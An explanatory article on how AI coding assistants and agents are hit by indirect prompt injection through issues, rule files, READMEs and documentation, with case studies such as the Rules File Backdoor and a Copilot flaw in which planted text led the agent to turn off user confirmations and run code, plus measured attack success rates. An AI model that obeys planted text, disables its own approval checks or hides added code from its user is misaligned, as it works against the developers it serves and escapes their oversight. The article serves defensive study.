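# Prompt injection and insecure security advice from AI coding tools

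## AI coding tools and two ways they can make software less secure

AI coding tools use a language model to help people write and maintain software. They suggest and explain code, review changes that other people propose, and answer questions about security. The newer ones also run commands and edit files while the developer does something else. These tools can make software less secure in two ways. An outsider can plant text where the tool will read it, and that text can steer the tool into working for the outsider. The tool can also give bad security advice with no outsider involved, because language models make mistakes.

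### From code completion to coding agents

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes by predicting one token (a small piece of text) after another. The text that a user or a program gives it is the prompt. Its context window holds everything it can refer to while it writes a response, including the response so far, and is separate from its training data. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the window to a "working memory" in its documentation page *Context windows*.

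Along with the user's question, a coding tool puts the vendor's standing instructions, project files, earlier parts of the conversation and the output of programs it has run into this window. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that all of this arrives as a single stream of tokens, with no structural boundary between the developer's instructions and text from elsewhere. The model has to work out from the text itself whose instruction it is reading, such as one in a stranger's bug report, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

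Early tools of this sort did code completion: the developer typed, and the tool proposed the next line or block. Chat tools added explanations and longer answers, but a person still had to copy the code into the project. A coding agent removes that step. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, define one as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. The loop goes roughly like this:

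1. An ordinary program around the model, the harness, sends it the task and a list of available tools.
2. The model replies, and its reply may contain a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file, run the project's tests or fetch a web page.
3. The harness carries out the request, in some settings only after the user has agreed.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and queries the model again, until the model reports that the task is complete.

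The fourth step matters most for security because the model now reads whatever the file or web page contained before it chooses its next action. A person could intervene at the third step, but a long task can involve many requests, so agents offer auto-approval, a setting that lets them run commands they classify as safe without asking. "Coding assistant" is the general term for all these tools, and a coding agent is one that also acts by itself.

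Agents take in text through two further channels that completion tools mostly lacked. One is the instruction file, which the harness loads automatically and which typically explains how to build and test the project and which conventions to follow. AGENTS.md is a common name for it, and Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, also uses CLAUDE.md. The other channel is a connection to an outside service such as a database, a calendar or a team's chat. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that data owners expose their data through servers, and AI applications connect to those servers as clients. MCP had more than 10,000 active public servers by December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025).

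### One change, from request to release

Suppose a few volunteers maintain an open-source booking system that sports clubs install on their own servers. They keep the code in a repository on GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform. A repository holds all of a project's files and the history of every revision. A text file called the README introduces the project to visitors. The system has no way for club members to reset forgotten passwords.

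Adding that feature is a small job, but there are several ways to make it insecure. Usually the site emails the member a link containing a secret code. The code should be hard to guess, work only once, and expire soon. The page should also give the same reply whether or not an email address belongs to an account, because otherwise anyone could use it to check whether someone is a member.

The work begins when a member opens an issue, a note in the repository that requests a feature or reports a fault. According to GitHub's glossary, anyone can open an issue on a public repository, so issues are untrusted content, meaning text that someone outside the project could have written. Opening an issue may start an automated workflow, a job that the platform runs when an event occurs. Workflows traditionally ran fixed scripts, and one of GitHub's examples adds a label to each new issue. Some projects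 now use a triage agent to label, sort or deduplicate issues, so a stranger's text reaches an AI tool before any maintainer has looked at it. The agent's label can also be a minor piece of security advice, since it may mark the issue as a routine request or an urgent report of a flaw.

To attach the label, the workflow needs an access token, a credential that lets a program read or change a repository or another service. GitHub creates a token for each job and restricts it to the repository that contains the workflow. The token expires when the job finishes, and on GitHub's own machines it lasts at most six hours. An agent can still do damage within these limits. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents in GitHub workflows, describes agents that hold such a token and can also post public comments, run commands on the machine that executes the job and, in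 some configurations, trigger further workflows.

A maintainer picks up the request and asks a coding assistant how password reset should work. The answer is direct security advice. She then hands the job to a coding agent on her own computer. The agent reads the issue and its comments, the README, the existing source code and the instruction file. Outside contributors may have written parts of any of these. The agent may also search the web or query a service through MCP, which brings in text from people with no connection to the project. The code it writes is also security advice, even if she didn't ask about security, because the lines that generate the secret code and set its lifetime determine how safe the feature is.

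The agent proposes a dependency for sending the email. A dependency is a package of code that other people wrote and that the project will rely on. Proposing one is also a security recommendation, because the package will run inside the booking system, and it may be abandoned, have a known flaw or not exist. To learn how the package works, the agent reads documentation written by strangers.

The finished change becomes a pull request, a proposed change to the repository that others can discuss and review before a maintainer merges it. A volunteer whom nobody on the project knows could have submitted the same feature. In that case, a review agent, which another workflow starts, reads a title, a description and changed files that all come from a stranger. A busy maintainer may rely heavily on the agent's review as security advice, and if the agent doesn't comment on the secret code, she may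 well assume that the code is sound. If a test fails, an agent may also read the error log, which can include text that a dependency printed, and propose a fix.

After the merge, a final workflow publishes a release, the packaged version that the clubs install. Mistakes spread from this point. Isbarov and colleagues observe that a compromise of an open-source project affects everyone downstream who uses what it publishes. The feature will also keep creating work for AI tools. A year later, someone may report that the secret codes are easy to guess. The report is untrusted content, and the maintainer may well ask an assistant whether it is true and how to fix the fault.

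### How common these agents are

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish an "action" (GitHub's word for a reusable workflow component) that lets projects run the company's agents in their workflows. Isbarov and colleagues report that a GitHub search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's. Some of these workflows may never run, and the search does not show how many start on a stranger's contribution without a maintainer's approval, the arrangement that exposes a project most.

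Coding agents in general, including those that developers start themselves, are much more widespread. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces that agents leave, such as instruction files and co-author lines in the record of changes, and estimated that 22 to 29% of the projects had adopted an agent by February 2026. Their follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), applied the same method to 12,794 projects created after late August 2025 and estimated adoption at 72 to 76%. A fresh run on the older projects gave 26 to 33%. The figure for new projects probably overstates adoption in software at large, because many of them are themselves tools for AI agents. The method can also undercount, because it misses agents whose traces developers have switched off. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports nearly a million pull requests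 by agents in 2025, across more than a hundred thousand popular repositories.

### Steered actions, bad advice and steered advice

A vulnerability is a flaw in a piece of software that someone can exploit to do what its owner does not permit, such as reading private data or taking over an account. Security specialists classify these flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list of types of software weakness. For example, CWE-640 is a weak mechanism for recovering a forgotten password, and CWE-338 is the use of a random-number generator whose output an attacker can predict. A separate public catalogue assigns a CVE number to each known vulnerability it lists in a specific product. An insecure recommendation is code, a setting, a package or advice from an AI tool that creates a vulnerability, or leaves one in place, if someone acts on it.

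The security risks of AI coding tools differ in whether an outsider planted content for the tool to read, and in whether the harm comes from what the tool does or what it recommends.

An outsider can steer the tool's actions. Someone might open an issue in the booking project with text that leads the triage agent to reveal its access token in a public comment. In this technique, called indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a model reads while working, so that the model will act on them. The damage depends largely on the agent's permissions. Isbarov and colleagues use the software developer Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" for the most dangerous arrangement, in which one agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out.

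An AI coding tool can also give insecure advice without an attacker's involvement. For example, an assistant asked for a password-reset feature might generate the secret code with an ordinary random-number function, the mistake that CWE-338 describes. The reset emails and links would still work and the tests would pass, but an attacker who noticed the flaw could exploit it later. Limiting the tool's permissions hardly helps, because a chat assistant with no tools can make the same mistake and the maintainer will add the code herself.

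In the other case, an outsider steers the advice. An attacker could submit a reset feature with predictable codes, along with text that leads the review agent to overlook them. No credentials leave the project, and the agent runs no unusual commands. Isbarov and colleagues call this judgment manipulation and treat it separately from credential theft. It is hard to detect because the only outward sign is a missing warning.

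(An agent can also do harm by its own mistake, for example by deleting the wrong folder. That is mainly a problem of reliability.)

Whether an AI tool's output is advice or an action depends on the project's settings. A review agent's approval is advice if a maintainer reads it and then decides, but an action if the repository merges whatever the agent approves. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Preventing an agent from running commands can stop the theft of a token, but it does nothing about predictable reset codes. A program that scans code for weaknesses may catch that flaw, whether it came from a model's error or an attacker's text, but it cannot undo the theft of a token.

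Researchers usually measure how well planted text works by its attack success rate, the share of attempted injections in a test that make the agent follow the planted instructions. The rate applies only to the texts, tools and settings tested, and studies differ in what they count as one attempt. Isbarov and colleagues, for instance, counted attack scenarios when they compared defences, and ran each scenario five times. A low rate is less reassuring where strangers can try again for free. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker who opens a hundred issues has about a 63% chance of at least one success. Unprompted bad advice has no attack success rate because nobody is attacking, so researchers measure how often a tool's code or answers contain a weakness.

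## What counts as prompt injection in a code repository

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model reads so that the model follows them. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the tool's input box. Repositories mostly face indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts the instructions in other content the tool reads. A stranger usually can't type into a maintainer's assistant but can easily open an issue for it to read.

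### Where the idea came from

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was given text to translate that contained an instruction to ignore the task and output a silly phrase instead. GPT-3 output the phrase, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. The next day Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He pointed out that developers were building products by joining their own instructions and a user's text into one string, so anyone who supplied the text could try the same trick on the product.

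Two months later, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) measured prompt injection on 35 example applications. It distinguished goal hijacking, which makes the model print text the attacker chose, from prompt leaking, which makes the model reveal the developer's hidden instructions. The main success rates were 58.6% for hijacking and 23.6% for leaking, but the models are long obsolete, so these figures are now only of historical interest. In this early work, the attacker was a user of the application.

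Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. They planted instructions in material that an application would fetch for an innocent user. One target was GitHub Copilot, then a code-completion tool. They put instructions in a comment inside a software package, and when a developer opened the package in an editor, the comment could enter the model's context and change the code it suggested. The attack worked in small examples but was very sensitive to context and much less effective in larger applications. Copilot could also only suggest code, so the developer still had to accept it. A coding agent that reads the same comment may be able to run commands.

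Issues are slightly confusing to classify because a triage agent's main input is text written by a stranger. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, still classify planted issues and pull requests as indirect injection, along with instruction files and code comments. That seems right, since the agent's users are the maintainers, not the stranger.

### Attacks that are easy to confuse with it

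A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its maker's rules, for example by explaining how to make a weapon, and usually the user wants the answer. In a prompt injection, the requested action may be ordinary, such as adding a label, and the problem is who asked for it. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a jailbreak as a malicious prompt disguised as a benign one, and an injection as ordinary input disguised as system-level instructions. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two tend to ignore injection because they regard an embarrassing answer as the model vendor's problem. An attacker can also combine the two. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak but complied when similar text arrived through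 a web page.

Training-data poisoning changes the model itself: an attacker gets material into the training data, which can affect anyone who uses the model. Injected text leaves the model unchanged and works only while it is in the context window, although Greshake and colleagues demonstrated that an agent with a memory can store the text and load it again in a later session. They also note that injection requires less skill and money than attacks on the model itself, and almost no control over the model.

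Planted instructions do nothing until a model reads them, whereas ordinary malicious code does its damage when a computer executes it, whether or not an AI tool is involved. The file that carries the instructions need not contain any malware or code, according to Liu and colleagues, and the wording can be neutral enough to pass for a normal project requirement. The instructions may then lead an agent to download malicious code, in which case the attack involves both prompt injection and malicious code.

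Shell injection into a workflow is the attack closest to prompt injection, because both can arrive in the same issue. Some workflows paste an issue's title or text into a shell command, so an attacker can write text that the machine runs as a command. No model is involved, and the project can fix the fault by changing the workflow to handle the text purely as data. Nakibly and Babo (2026) therefore left such payloads out of their count in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, a study of hidden AI-directed text on GitHub.

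### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. Suppose the booking system lets a member search by name, and its code builds the query by pasting the name into a line of SQL. An attacker can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database will execute it. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the name separately, so the database never interprets the name as a command.

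In 2022 Willison hoped for a model with one input for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model already accepted separate inputs, but it still followed instructions placed in the data input. By April 2023 he thought the idea was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the architecture language models used at the time.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. A database engine processes commands and stored values differently, so a program can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Developers can mark some tokens as data or train the model to give them less weight, but the model has no built-in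 distinction between data and instructions. The article concludes that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection has been. This is a judgement about how today's models work, and the article does not prove it.

Another difference would remain even if models had separate inputs for instructions and data. A member's name never needs to act as a command, so a database can always treat it as data, but much of the text in a repository is there to tell people, and now agents, what to do.

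### Why the text alone cannot settle what to obey

The argument that a model can't tell from a sentence's wording whether to act on it rests on three claims: instructions and data reach the model as one sequence, useful work requires following some of the text in a repository's files, and an outsider can imitate any written sign of authority. There is a reasonable objection to each claim.

One objection to the claim about one sequence is that the sequence has labels. The harness marks which parts came from the vendor, the user and a tool, and developers train models to respect that order. *On Task, Off Track* calls this order the "instruction hierarchy", in which system instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank those in third-party content. A stranger cannot easily forge the labels if the harness removes imitations from the text, as Nakibly and Babo did when they used models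 to classify hidden text. Training models to respect the hierarchy reduces successful attacks but does not eliminate them.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to show why some error must remain in distinguishing trusted from untrusted text. They treat the problem as guessing from the model's internal representation of a text whether it came from a trusted source. The lowest possible error depends on the total variation distance d between the distributions of the two kinds of representation, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If trusted and untrusted texts are equally common, the lowest possible error is (1 − d)/2, which is 1% for d = 0.98. The result doesn't establish how large d is in a real model, and it holds only for architectures without an enforced separation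 between control and content. Even if the average error is low, a model may still be vulnerable, because an attacker can deliberately write text that falls in the overlap.

Labels also show which channel text came through, not who wrote it. When an agent fetches an issue thread, a maintainer's comment and a stranger's reply can arrive in the same tool result, under the same label.

Even a model that could tell perfectly which text is data would still have to follow some of it. A maintainer who asks an agent to build the booking system expects it to follow the steps in the README. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) tested a method that marks text as data with annotations beyond the tokens themselves. In every attack that still succeeded, the developer had explicitly asked the model to use the data as instructions, which gave the planted steps the developer's authority.

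*On Task, Off Track* (2026) proposes a sensible rule: untrusted content may guide the task, but it cannot authorise a departure from it. A README may tell the agent how to run the tests, for example, but it cannot authorise sending the project's passwords to an outside address. The rule is harder to apply when the planted instruction is on topic, because a filter must then separate it from legitimate task content, as *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out. An attacker may also keep the agent's action the same and change only a detail, such as who receives a message. Whether that counts as a departure depends on what the user authorised, which the file doesn't record.

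An outsider can fake authority by writing a note in capital letters, using an official title or claiming that a maintainer has already approved something. In a Microsoft repository, Nakibly and Babo found an issue with a hidden note disguised as an internal message instructing the project's triage agent to let the issue through. However, GitHub records which account posted each comment, so a program can check the account and accept approvals only from the project's own members and bots, as Nakibly and Babo recommend.

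I think this objection succeeds, but it supports the conclusion, because the proof of identity comes from the platform and not from the text. That proof also has gaps. GitHub copies a project's issue template into every new issue, so the project's words appear under a stranger's name. A bot that passes on users' requests puts strangers' words under the project's name. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues more generally that if an honest situation and an attack look the same to the agent when it must decide, any fixed policy will either allow the attack or block the honest request. The paper adds that its theorem does not establish that such pairs always exist, since this depends on what the agent can verify. Better verification therefore reduces the problem, although it may not remove it.

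### Confused deputies and the lethal trifecta

David C suggests that designers think of prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with low privileges tricks a program with higher privileges into acting for them. In the booking project, a stranger cannot read the workflow's access token, but the triage agent may be able to. Developers can usually fix this kind of flaw in conventional software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to use ordinary, non-AI safeguards to limit what the model can do. He says the worst case is the same as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools.

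He also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Followed strictly, the rule would stop a triage agent from labeling issues, because a stranger on GitHub normally can't label issues in someone else's project. A project has to make an exception for labeling, but it can limit its exceptions to privileges that would do little harm if misused, and a wrong label does far less harm than misuse of a token that can change the code.

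The "lethal trifecta", a more specific warning about data theft, is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Willison gives the example of GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues, open private repositories and create pull requests. A stranger's issue could therefore lead an agent to copy private material into a public place. Loading an image from an outside address, or offering the user a link to click, can also be enough to send information out. MCP makes the combination more likely because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources, each of which may look harmless on its own.

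Removing any one of the three abilities blocks this kind of theft, but not every injection. A review agent with no access to secrets and no outside connection can still approve a bad change, which harms the project's code. Both cases are examples of the confused deputy problem.

### One issue, two documents

People write GitHub issues, pull requests and READMEs in Markdown, a plain-text notation that the site turns into a formatted page. Some of the raw text, such as HTML comments, does not appear on the page. Projects have long used these comments to guide contributors. Nakibly and Babo explain that most agents receive the raw text, including the comments, so an agent may read text that a maintainer looking at the page does not see.

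Text in a repository is sometimes hidden from human reviewers even when there is no attacker. In a pull request to pandas-stubs, a Python project, someone hid a full plan for splitting the work into five smaller pull requests and marked it as an AI agent's plan. The plan was benign, but a reviewer who looked only at the page would not have known that an agent was working from it. The same README can also hide a sentence on one site and show it on another, because GitHub removes some styling that package registries and documentation sites apply.

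Prompt injection can be in plain view. For example, an agent can follow a sentence planted halfway down a long bug report that the maintainer only skimmed. Hidden text can also be legitimate, and most of the hidden text for AI tools that Nakibly and Babo found was not an attack.

### Whose agent, and against whose interests

Earlier studies of the open web sorted injections by what they tried to achieve. Nakibly and Babo argue that this fails on GitHub, where the same words can be harmless or malicious depending on who wrote them and whose agent they address. A project can legitimately tell its own triage agent to skip an issue, but it is an attack if an outsider tells that agent to skip a security check. They therefore define an attack by its victim. Hidden text counts as an attack if it aims to turn someone else's agent against the person or project that agent works for, whether the author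 is an outsider or the repository's owner.

Fleet, an open-source project, has a pull request template that asks any AI agent filling it in to name its tool and model. In the pull request that Nakibly and Babo examined, the agent did so. This works the same way as indirect prompt injection, since someone other than the agent's user put an instruction in content the agent was reading. Nakibly and Babo classify the instruction as defensive text because the project is setting terms for contributions and does not harm the contributor. A contributor who wanted to hide their use of AI might disagree, but it would be odd to say the project must respect that wish.

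Some teams hide instructions for their own AI reviewer in a pull request, such as a request to write reviews in Japanese. There is no victim, because the team is steering its own tool. But this is a clumsy way to configure the tool, and it gets project members used to hidden instructions.

The hardest case is a feature request. The owner of Kings_Herald, a small game bot on the chat service Discord, lets users ask for new features. The bot files each request as a GitHub issue, and a coding agent that can change the code implements it. One request asked for a new command. Hidden text in the request asked for the command to also give the requester a large award of points whenever anyone used it. The request also told the agent to keep the award secret during review. The issue was still online in November 2026, but Nakibly and Babo's census only records what people post, so it doesn't show whether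 the attack succeeded. This agent's job is to follow users' requests, so a rule against obeying instructions in issues would make it useless. If the owner had asked for the award, it would have been a normal feature. It is an attack because the requester wanted the owner's agent to work against the owner, as the demand for secrecy makes fairly clear.

Nakibly and Babo exclude instructions that owners plant in their own repositories to test their own agents, because those owners are not attacking anyone. But they do count a README in which a project's lead developer hid an instruction for visitors' agents to buy a digital token, because the victims would be the visitors. They exclude an outsider's probe only if it is clearly a test and clearly cannot do harm, since an attacker could also claim to be running a test.

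Applying this definition takes investigation. Reviewers had to look at the visible text, the repository and sometimes its code. They confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items that an AI classifier had labelled as attacks. Some cases still require judgement, particularly when distinguishing a security researcher's probe from a real attack.

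## Instructions planted in repository files and documentation

Developers often open other people's projects to try a tool, reuse some code or find out how a feature works. Suppose the maintainer of the booking system downloads a calendar component's repository from GitHub, opens the folder in her editor and asks a coding agent to get the component running. The agent reads files she has never looked at, and any command it runs has the same access to her computer as she does.

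To exploit this, an attacker has to get text into one of those files. The attacker may own the repository or contribute to it through a pull request. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers also take over maintainers' accounts and poison projects that people already trust.

### Three entry points

*Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three places in a repository where planted text can reach a model: instruction files, documentation and source code. These places differ in how likely the agent is to read the text and how much authority the text has.

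Instruction files have the most authority because the harness passes them to the model as system-level guidance in every session. An attacker doesn't need to disguise text planted in one, since the file exists to tell the agent what to do. Developers also copy these files from strangers. The AI code editor Cursor calls them rules, and one public collection of Cursor rules has more than 33,000 stars on GitHub. In some automated workflows, the instruction file can come from an unmerged pull request.

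A README has less authority because the model receives it through a tool, as third-party content. But agents almost always open it when they need to understand a project.

Comments in source code reach the agent the same way, but it may never open the file that contains them. Comments usually describe the code around them, so an instruction to run something is more out of place there than in a README. File names can reach the agent too. The coding editor Windsurf put them into its prompt, and Liu and colleagues note in their 2026 overview that an attacker could use a file name to steal data (CVE-2025-36730).

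### The Rules File Backdoor

The best-known attack through an instruction file is the "Rules File Backdoor", which the security company Pillar Security disclosed on 18 March 2025. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, describes a rule file that looked like ordinary advice on writing web pages but also contained instructions in invisible characters. Cursor read the file, and when the user asked for a simple web page, it wrote one in the project that loaded a script from an address the attacker controlled. Its reply did not mention the script. Karliner demonstrated the same attack on GitHub Copilot.

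The attacker mainly steers the code that the tool writes, and the harm begins when someone opens the finished page. Karliner warns that a rule file could also push an assistant towards weak encryption or missing input checks. The file affects every team member's later sessions in the project, and it often survives when someone copies the project to start their own version. These demonstrations show that the attack can work, but not how often it does.

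Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and it kept to that position after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub replied on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May GitHub added a warning on its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text. The warning helps people who view the file on the site, but it doesn't address instructions written in plain words.

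### Settings files and an agent's own permissions

Many editors keep a project's settings in files inside the project folder, and some of these settings control which actions need the user's approval. If an agent can edit these files without asking, planted text can lead it to remove the approval requirements that the user chose.

Microsoft fixed a flaw of this kind in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773, in August 2025. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on a security researcher's blog, explains how the flaw worked. In the editor VS Code, Copilot's agent could create and change files in the project folder without approval, and it saved the changes immediately. One experimental project setting, present in the ordinary version of the editor, turned off all confirmations.

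In the demonstration, the developer had never switched on auto-approval. Copilot read a source file with planted instructions, turned off the confirmations and ran a program on the developer's machine. The program was only a calculator, but the researcher also showed that an attacker could take remote control of the computer. A version with instructions written in invisible characters worked several times but was unreliable, because models often refused it and VS Code usually marks such characters.

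The researcher reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the issue. Two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzouk, had also found it. Microsoft's advisory of 12 August, reproduced in stack.watch's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), describes a command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker execute code locally. The record in MITRE's CVE catalogue rates the possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, and lists the attack as requiring some action by the user. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 13 August.

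The vulnerability database GCVE lists Visual Studio 2022 as the affected product, from version 17.14.0 up to the fix in 17.14.12, but the demonstration used VS Code, a different editor. Liu and colleagues describe what appears to be the same flaw under another number, CVE-2025-62222.

The August patch did not fully fix the problem. Embrace The Red had already warned about other files that an agent could edit to run code, including lists of MCP servers and the configuration of a second agent in the same folder. On 27 November 2025 Marzouk announced that he had bypassed the patch and that Microsoft had released another fix, tracked as CVE-2025-64660. His post, which Intruder reproduces on its page about the original flaw, also promised a disclosure called IDEsaster within ten days. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is an editor with built-in tools for running and testing code.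 The bypass illustrates why it is hard to protect such an editor one setting at a time. Its designers assumed that only the user would change its settings files, but an agent with write access can use any feature those files control.

A tool can also act on a project's configuration before its user has agreed to anything. Liu and colleagues list CVE-2025-59536 in Claude Code among flaws involving settings and configuration files, and say many of these attacks start before the developer sees a startup warning. In another Claude Code flaw they describe, CVE-2025-65099, a poisoned configuration file in a project caused code to run before Claude Code asked whether the developer trusted the folder. The developer did not have to type a request, switch on auto-approval or grant a permission.

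If the harness itself runs the code, the attacker doesn't need to persuade a model, so this is closer to an ordinary software vulnerability than to prompt injection. The remedy is also ordinary, which is for the tool to wait for the user's answer before it acts on anything in the folder. Liu and colleagues' overview lists flaws in OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and the editor Zed in the same group, so more than one company has made this mistake.

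### Documentation from outside the project

Some agents look up documentation while they work, either on the web or through an MCP server that returns the current manual for a package. This text is not in the repository, so a developer who checked every file there would still miss instructions planted in the documentation.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, simulated an attack in which a user asked a coding assistant to write a program to analyse an attached collection of posts from X, one of which contained planted instructions. The assistant wrote the program but added a function that would fetch commands from an attacker's server and run them, which it presented as a way to get more data. The attacker did not need to know which programming language the user had chosen, because the assistant adapted the backdoor to the code.

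The user still had to run the program, but the researchers note that an assistant with terminal access might have run it without the user. Documentation could be an even easier place to hide such a request than social media posts, since readers expect it to contain code and installation steps. According to Liu and colleagues, versions of Cursor before 2.0 had a similar flaw that allowed a web page with hidden instructions to make the agent run commands without approval (CVE-2026-31854).

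### How often poisoned rule files worked

A disclosure usually shows one successful attack, chosen by the person who found it. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures how often such attacks succeed, using a testing program called AIShellJack. The program contains 314 planted instructions that cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do during and after a break-in. These techniques include searching for passwords and creating new user accounts.

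The researchers put each instruction into a rule file, placed the file in a real project and asked the agent to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does). They used five projects and rule files for different programming tasks. The agents could run any command without approval. Each test ran once, for up to three minutes. The program then compared the agent's commands with those the attacker wanted.

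In Cursor's automatic mode, which chooses a model for the user, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. On the TypeScript project, the researchers also compared editors and models:

| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Automatic choice | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
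| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The 84% figure applies only to Cursor, though people often cite it for both editors. The highest rate for Copilot was 52.2%. The two editors produced quite different results with the same model, so the risk depends on the software around a model as well as on the model. The tools and models tested date from mid-2025, and the rates may be very different for current ones.

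The test counted an attack as successful even if the agent ran only part of the harmful command. Two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. They agreed with the automated result on 99.1% and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully carried out the intended action. Counting partial execution therefore doesn't explain the high rates. Auto-approval probably matters more, since the researchers gave their agents the widest permissions available and did not measure how often users would have rejected a command.

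Instructions to explore the computer succeeded 91.1% of the time, compared with 68.2% for those to obtain credentials and 55.6% for those to send data out. The last figure is less certain because it comes from only nine instructions, each tested on five projects. Wording mattered more than the type of attack. In a small test with 20 of the instructions, the number that succeeded ranged from 0 to 19 across five ways of presenting them. An average over one set of planted texts is therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker who can try several versions would succeed.

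The user's request made less difference. For each of five requests, including several that did not mention the rule file, between 15 and 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded. In another test, with different planted text, Cursor wrote potentially harmful code into the project itself in 277 of 314 attempts. Restricting the agent's terminal would not remove that danger, because the developer might run the code later.

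### Where the text sits

AIShellJack tested only rule files. Day and colleagues planted text in different places in a repository to see how its position affected the attack's success. They tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the open-source coding agent OpenCode. The user always asked the agent to explain what the project did and how its code was organised. The planted text was an instruction to run a harmless script, so the researchers could confirm each success from the script's output.

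They split the attack success rate into two parts:

ASR = R × C

R is the share of sessions in which the agent opened the file with the planted text, and C is the share of those sessions in which it then ran the script. R is 1 for an instruction file because the harness always loads it. Day and colleagues call instruction files the entry point with the highest success rate, but their main results give figures only for READMEs and source files.

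When the text was at the start of the README, the agent opened the file in about nine out of ten sessions. Across 1,261 sessions on 100 repositories, the attack succeeded 44.0% of the time in simple projects, where one or two files held most of the code, and 26.5% of the time in the most modular group, where the code was split among many files.

Day and colleagues suggest that developers could lower their risk by making projects more modular. The evidence is fairly weak because they compared different projects rather than reorganising the same one. Modular projects may differ in other ways, such as their programming language, and the success rate ranged from 22% for Java to 50% for Ruby. A developer who opens someone else's project also can't choose how modular it is.

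The researchers ran the remaining tests on ten of the repositories. Instructions planted in source code succeeded in 38% of sessions when the file was two folders deep, 24% at three folders and 8.5% at four. At four folders, the agent opened the file less often and was also less likely to obey the instructions in it. So it isn't safe to ignore source code, even though a comment has less formal authority than an instruction file.

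A plain instruction in a README worked best near the top, where agents that had read it ran the script 8% of the time, compared with 4% in the middle and 2% at the end. A differently formatted version did best at the end, at 20%, so a reviewer cannot skip the last part of a long file. Plain text near the top succeeded in only 6 or 7% of sessions in this test. In another test on the same ten repositories, README text succeeded in 25.7% of sessions, so small changes in the set-up can evidently make a large difference.

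That other test also showed that an instruction file can counter planted text. When the researchers added an AGENTS.md that told the agent not to run scripts it found in the repository, the success rate of attacks through the README fell from 25.7% to 10.2%. An attacker who controls the repository would not include such a warning. All of these results come from one model in one agent, and they may not apply to Claude Code, Codex or a stronger model.

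### What the user asks for

Zhu and colleagues kept the attack fixed and varied the user's request. They planted code in 20 real projects. The code would send a system file to an outside address, and an attack succeeded if the file reached a test server. The main experiment used OpenAI's agent Codex with GPT-5.4 and had 1,920 runs, about 480 for each type of request. The agents could act without approval.

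| Request | Attack success rate | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

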